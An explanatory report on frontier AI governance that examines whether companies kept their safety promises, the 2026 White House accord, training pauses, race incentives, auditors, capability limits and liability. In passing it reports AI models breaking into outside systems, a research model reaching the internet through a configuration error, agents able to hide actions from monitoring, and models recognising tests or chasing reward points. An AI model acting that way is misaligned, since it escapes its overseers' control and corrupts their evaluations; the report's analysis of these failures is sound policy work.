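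That is about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers found at screening, a gain a health service would give up by waiting. But earlier detection does not always save a life, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial also showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%, which matters in countries short of radiologists.

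The screening software is a specialised tool for reading images, not a frontier model. A blanket rule delaying AI in medicine would have held it back, but a rule limited to the largest general-purpose models would not have. The narrower rule could still postpone medical discoveries that those models would have made possible, and no trial can measure those discoveries in advance.

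## Have frontier AI companies kept their own safety promises?

Frontier developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and the companies whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 had safety policies at the time. It is often hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise, because the company wrote the promise, can rewrite it and holds most of the evidence.

### What the companies promised

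In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, with seven companies signing in July and eight in September. A sixteenth joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the companies promised to make sure their products were safe before release, secure their models and earn the public's trust. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

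Wang and colleagues note that the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. Under a literal reading, a company whose new model only matched its strongest rival's had promised nothing about that model. The White House reworded this limit when the second group signed.

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major American developers also promised, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to maintain and follow safety frameworks. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google its Frontier Safety Framework and xAI its Risk Management Framework. The details differ, but each framework requires a particular safeguard when a model crosses a set threshold for a dangerous capability. Anthropic's original policy went furthest, because the company promised to pause if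 it could not put the safeguard in place.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these frameworks to the rough first version of a product. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so he wanted companies to publish imperfect commitments early and improve them with experience. He suggested that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it left open. On this view, whether changing a framework breaks a promise depends on why the company changed it.

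Some companies have also designed their ownership to protect safety. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they should have less reason to favour profit over caution. The trust influences safety indirectly, through the directors it elects. Fortune reported in October 2026, based on the company's filing to go public, that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

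In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would make it a licensing requirement. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* adds that the first draft allowed 90 days and that technology companies had pushed for 14.

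### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, usually called the accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU's voluntary code, did not sign. The accord's four layers of controls and audits had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the dates below.

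| Layer | What each company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
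| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

According to Eastland, the accord carries no legal weight (*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be policing each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and the text names no auditors. The signatories did write that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

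The companies had also promised or begun some of these steps before, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, had already committed to using independent evaluators, so the accord is a bigger change for companies that had not.

The companies agreed to the dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The promise about the board is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the promised meeting, according to the White House wording quoted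 in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. No deadline had passed by the first week of December, so it is too early to say whether any company has kept to the accord.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

The 2023 commitments have a longer record. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%.

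The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

Wang and colleagues treated undisclosed compliance as no compliance, so their scores are best read as a measure of how much the public could find out. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it, perhaps for fear of helping thieves, scores zero. Scores can also be too high, since a company can describe a good practice and follow it badly.

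That finding is still serious, because one stated aim of the promises was to earn public trust. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies voluntarily disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form others can verify, and that future commitments be more specific. Their average is less informative about frontier companies, because the 16 include companies that do not build the most advanced models, and their evidence ends before the events of 2025 and 2026.

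### Disputes over the frameworks

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks how AI companies change their safety policies and whether they follow them. Gallagher presents its main findings and some of the companies' replies.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

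OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods. But OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability, so on its own reading it could not reliably tell when the safeguards were required. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before release.

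Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February it released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. The Midas Project infers that users had spent those seven days with an unannounced new model. If Google did run the further tests, it may have kept the substance of its promise, but outsiders had only Google's statement that it ran them.

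The xAI case is clearer because the company had set a numerical limit. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published a full framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

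These cases are all apparent failures, so we cannot infer from them how often companies followed their frameworks without anyone noticing. But they show that a company can later dispute even a fairly specific promise.

### Rewriting the promise

Anthropic changed its promises shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had been, in Gallagher's judgement, the strongest commitment of any frontier developer. To satisfy the law, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it files, but Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no legal force.

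In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not meet the safety thresholds. Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found a model dangerous, it would have been forced into a very costly slowdown while rivals carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

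Karnofsky's reason fits his earlier case for revising frameworks, because it describes a flaw the company discovered by using one. A rule that penalises honest testing may well be a bad rule. Kaplan's reason, by contrast, concerns what rivals were doing and would apply equally to a rule that worked perfectly. OpenAI had allowed for the same reasoning in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

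Anthropic announced the change to its policy rather than secretly breaking it, but people who had relied on its promise to pause lost that assurance just as models were becoming more dangerous.

### Warnings from staff

Employees can see whether a company's internal practice matches its public policy, and several who left in 2026 criticized their companies harshly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) describes a researcher who had worked at both companies and quit that month, saying that people who build the technology privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By early October, David Robinson, who had led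 the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports wrote that OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

Documents are better evidence of broken promises than protest resignations, because people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, and a fear of extinction does not show that a company broke a particular promise. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that staff raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the report, executives called for faster testing, and the company carried out that testing without appropriate security checks.

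### When companies held back

Companies have also slowed down or withheld products when no law required them to. The best example is Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model, which began in the same month that the company dropped its promise to pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post on X in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

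Anthropic announced in April that it was limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In a June review, the research group Epoch AI confirmed a jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering them in practice. Anthropic may therefore have overestimated part of the danger, but it gave up revenue to guard against it, even though its policy no longer required it to pause. Companies can do more than they promised as well as less.

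In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety. ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

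This looks like a framework working as intended, because a test result helped trigger a costly decision. The decision seems to have had little effect on sales. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was out by 11 September, and that its popularity had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

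Later that month a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. The company set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, and the company fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

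The pauses gave OpenAI time to make repairs, but outsiders could not check all of them. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said in October that they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

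### Anthropic's six weeks

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with them by the end of November, so on this point it was carrying out a recent promise.

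The second essay, published on 30 November, went further, saying that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused general release of new frontier models.

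Anthropic is using the time to make its weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

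Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can keep improving the methods it will use when the run starts. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

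Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the company did this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These estimates measure only delay. Six weeks spent securing the model weights could still prevent a theft, even if dangerous capabilities arrived on nearly the same date. But the benefit depends on what the company does with the time, and outsiders can see little of that.

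The commercial cost is also uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so its products arrived on time. Mowshowitz writes of the company's wider record in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

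Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run or will see the new one. Tech Trenches nonetheless believes the company did move it. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to go public, and a false statement to investors in such a filing could bring legal penalties.

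## What makes voluntary promises hold, and can independent auditors enforce them?

A company will usually keep a voluntary promise if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. The law already gives companies some reason to keep their promises, for instance when they describe their safety plans to investors. Customers, employees and shareholders can add pressure without any new statute.

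### What the market rewards

A bank that licenses an AI agent to handle its accounts will pay extra for one that doesn't leak records or move money by mistake, and will change supplier after a bad failure. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to prevent such failures. But the bank has almost no reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make a pathogen, because it would bear only a tiny share of the harm from an epidemic and would face the same epidemic if somebody else bought the unsafe model. It also cannot reward precautions it cannot observe, such as the developer's security for its model weights.

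OpenAI's year fits this pattern. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt that company, not OpenAI's subscribers. Some customers may have left over it, but in September demand for GPT-6 Astra still exceeded what OpenAI could serve.

Employees know far more than customers about what happens inside a company, and AI companies compete hard to hire them. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures, and Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about the practice's importance.

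Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices. That is a bad trade for anyone who thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate.

Investors have mixed incentives, because a disaster could wipe out the value of their shares but caution also costs them money. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's filing to go public lists its safety measures among the risks to the business, because they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

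### Two companies in a race

In a hypothetical case, two companies must each choose between being careful and going fast. The table gives one company's payoffs, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Company goes fast | 4 | 2 |
| Company goes fast and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, a company gets 1 more by going fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does. So both companies go fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the companies promise each other to be careful, each still gains by breaking the promise.

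A penalty of 2 for going fast makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival is careful, going fast now yields 2 and being careful yields 3. If the rival goes fast, the payoffs are 0 and 1. Both companies are therefore careful, and neither incurs the penalty.

The penalty has to be both reliable and large enough. Going fast gains a company 1, so if it expects to pay the penalty of 2 only half the time, the expected penalty just cancels the gain. If a company expected 10 from being alone in front, instead of 4, it would still have 8 after paying and would go fast.

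Given these numbers, companies should welcome a rule that binds all of them, because each prefers 3 to 2. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want outsiders to examine frontier models before public release.

Real companies differ from the two in the table because they face each other again with every new model. Suppose each agrees to be careful until the other goes fast, and then to go fast for good. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every round after that. If a company gives each round a fraction *d* of the weight of the round before, the later losses add up to

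*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

This is more than 1 whenever *d* is above one half, so companies that care enough about the future can stay careful without an outside penalty. But they have to notice cheating, and if a cheater can go unnoticed for three rounds, *d* has to be above about 0.79. An auditor that reveals cheating sooner therefore makes cooperation easier, even if it can't fine anyone. Cooperation also breaks down if a company thinks the next round will settle the contest, for example because its AI will soon be able to build its own successors.

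The companies currently see little of each other's conduct. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, complain about making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

Public pressure gives AI companies a reason to slow down. In a September poll cited by AP, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Politicians, recruits and customers can bring that pressure to bear on a company, but it does little to favor careful companies over careless ones unless people can tell which are which.

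A long lead also gives a company time to be cautious. A company a year ahead of its nearest rival could spend three months on safety and still be first. American developers rarely lead each other by that much, but they have a longer lead over Chinese companies than over each other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead over China at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each release for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Cutting the computing power that American companies use for research, however, would shrink their lead.

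Companies sometimes slow down alone, which they should never do according to the table. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's deliberate slowdown in training with Meta's acceleration. But OpenAI's models had been escaping from its test environments, so the company had selfish reasons to stop and repair the models, and the table leaves those reasons out.

### An industry regulator with government behind it

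Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes to supply the missing penalty by borrowing the self-regulatory organisation from finance. In this arrangement, companies in an industry write binding rules for one another while a government agency supervises them. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses their staff and is funded by their fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

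Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes something similar for frontier AI. Any company that has developed a frontier model would join a "frontier AI regulatory organization", which the industry would fund and a federal department would oversee. The organization would have both independent directors and industry representatives on its board, and it could pay market salaries, which government agencies usually cannot.

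The body would begin by checking procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor once a year to assess whether it had followed the framework. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would also attest to the body that it had complied. Once the body had developed scientific tests for dangerous capabilities, auditors would start testing the models themselves. Google proposes no specific penalty for a company that fails.

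Hassabis published his own proposal for an AI oversight body in July. Companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and he hoped the body could open by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the tests revealed a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

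Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, adds that testing could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States once it had proved effective. Foreign developers seeking American customers would then also have to comply, but a government building a model for its own military would not. The chief executive of Microsoft endorsed the plan, Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a similar body under the SEC. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected that the plan needed a precise timetable for becoming mandatory. As of early December, the companies instead had the September accord, under which each hires its own auditor.

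### What made earlier bodies work

A stockbroker who deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end the business. That threat is large enough to deter almost anyone, but Kahn collects evidence that FINRA often doesn't use its powers. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the table's terms, the penalty is smaller than the gain from going fast. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

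CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* proposes the electricity industry as a model for AI regulation. American utilities set up a reliability council in 1968, after a large blackout, and for decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that grid operators had broken several of those standards. In response, Congress made the standards compulsory in 2005 and let a federal regulator approve them, though the industry's engineers still write them.

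The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best case for self-regulation. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and its teams inspect and grade each plant. It does not publish the grades, but it shows chief executives how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers its assessments. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so the decline cannot be credited to INPO alone.

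The utilities had two advantages that AI companies lack. Most sold power in their own territories and hardly competed, so they could tell one another about their mistakes. They also knew that another meltdown anywhere could close every plant in the country. An AI disaster might also bring harsh rules on the whole industry, but a smaller failure at one company may send its customers to another. INPO was also backed by a regulator that could shut a plant down. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty, after INPO's criticism had failed to fix the plant's problems.

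### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor can see

An auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason not to upset it. Under both the accord and Google's plan, the developer picks and pays its own auditor. A shared body could remove much of this problem by collecting a levy from every developer and assigning the auditors itself, though it would still depend on the industry as a whole. FINRA can offend any one of its more than 3,000 member firms with little risk to its budget, but a frontier body might have only six members, each paying a large share.

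That makes capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, a serious danger. Google says that the board should weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". In *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a shorter post on his proposal, Thomas replies that every regulatory system faces capture, and that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying. An official body would at least make them argue in public, with the government and outsiders taking part. He also wants companies to lend their researchers to the committees that write the audit rules. This would bring in expertise that outsiders lack, but those researchers would then return to jobs at the companies that must follow the rules.

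Auditors' access to information may matter more than their funding. According to AP, METR, which has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others for years, takes donations but no fees, though the companies give it access to their models and free computing credits. Between mid-August and late October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kind of evidence removed.

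Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. His concern is legitimate, but it is also a convenient excuse. The auditor could address it by showing the full evidence to government officials with security clearance and publishing only the findings.

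Google's plan would give auditors far less access. They would see "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents (such as model cards)", companies could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, and the report would go confidentially to the new body. Auditors with documents alone could have caught xAI releasing a model that broke the company's own numerical limit on lying, but they would probably have missed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, including to systems and data (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). That access is much better, as long as a company under pressure cannot withdraw it.

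### Licensed private verifiers

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a system called regulatory markets. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the results.

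The first major bill to use this idea was California's SB 813. The Dispatch explains that the state's Attorney General would have licensed the private bodies, and that a developer who met a body's standards would have received protection from tort claims over misuse of its models. Hadfield and Clark's proposal requires companies to buy regulation, whereas SB 813 made it voluntary and offered this protection as a reward. People injured by a certified model would have lost their claims against the developer. Under the two milder laws California passed in September 2026, an audit can help reduce a company's liability but doesn't remove it.

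A company that can choose its verifier has a reason to choose the most lenient one. The government can counter this by checking results, which works well for frequent harms. If chatbots checked by one verifier give teenagers dangerous advice more often than those checked by another, officials will eventually see it in the data. But a catastrophe may happen once or never, and until it does, strict and lax verifiers will have the same record. So officials would have to judge the verifiers' methods directly, which requires the expertise they had hoped to get from the verifiers.

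According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, states are starting with the easier harms, building opt-in markets for risks such as unreliable business software and chatbots that encourage self-harm. For catastrophic risks, the article proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation set the acceptable level of risk and that independent testers examine the models. The center may be too unstable for that job. Kahn reports that its head resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic.

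### Can rivals agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown by AI companies looks a lot like such an agreement. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies can usually share test methods and safety standards without trouble, but an agreement about when to release a model or how much to train it is riskier.

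Close government supervision reduces the antitrust risk, because courts have let securities regulation displace antitrust law where the two conflict. Kahn notes that the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, which may help explain why the administration considered it. A purely private body that coordinated slowdowns, as Hassabis suggested, would have a much weaker antitrust defense.

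### Agreed limits on capability

Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, raise those limits as safety methods improve, and cross each one only after showing they have sufficient safeguards. They favour perplexity as the measure of capability, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

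Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first perplexity limit that none will cross until they reach a specific AI monitoring milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in text it has not seen before, and lower is better. Pachocki reports its logarithm, also called the loss, on OpenAI's internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

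Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Companies test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare, and perplexity misses the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. He also concedes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level, which makes it hard to say where a safe limit would be. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its products improved enormously. He still thinks the measure is useful alongside others.

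Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that a limit based on loss alone would restrict the wrong models. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his examples, which compare loss with Anthropic's version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI.

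| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that does not change the loss. Kaplan warns that companies facing a limit on loss would rely more heavily on that stage, and flawed scoring there can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in its larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that trend is real, a cap on the first stage of training might keep companies using worse-behaved models. But newer models are better at recognising tests, so their scores may understate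 their misalignment.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer. The three state laws use that threshold, and Google would use it as a stopgap, so computation may be an even worse guide to capability than perplexity.

Kaplan wants to combine several checks instead of relying on a single limit: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors stationed inside companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next. Companies would find this combination harder to game than one number, but also harder to agree on, because each check involves judgement.

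An agreed limit would define what counts as going fast, but someone would still have to catch and penalize the companies that cross it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders cannot verify figures that OpenAI calculates on its own private code. Amodei, by contrast, wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to do the testing, with legal power to block training or release. His reason, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), is that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

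## How would liability push developers to take care?

Lawsuits could supply the penalty that voluntary promises lack. How strongly they push developers to take care depends partly on whether victims must prove the developer was careless.

### What a careful company pays

Suppose a company wants to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $2 billion of harm to outsiders. A precaution costing $10 million would cut the chance to 1%, which would lower the expected harm from $40 million to $20 million.

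Under negligence, a court weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented, a comparison the American judge Learned Hand turned into a formula in 1947. It would be unreasonable for a company not to spend $10 million to prevent $20 million of expected harm. If the company takes the precaution, it owes nothing even if the harm occurs. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the harm that the precaution fails to prevent.

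| Company's expected cost | Skips the precaution | Takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $40 million | $10 million |
| Strict liability | $40 million | $30 million |

The company takes the precaution under both negligence and strict liability, but who pays for the remaining $20 million in harm can affect whether it releases the model. Suppose the release would earn $25 million before these costs. A company liable only for negligence makes $15 million after paying for the precaution, so it releases the model even though outsiders lose more than it gains. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the remaining harm and would lose $5 million, so it drops the project.

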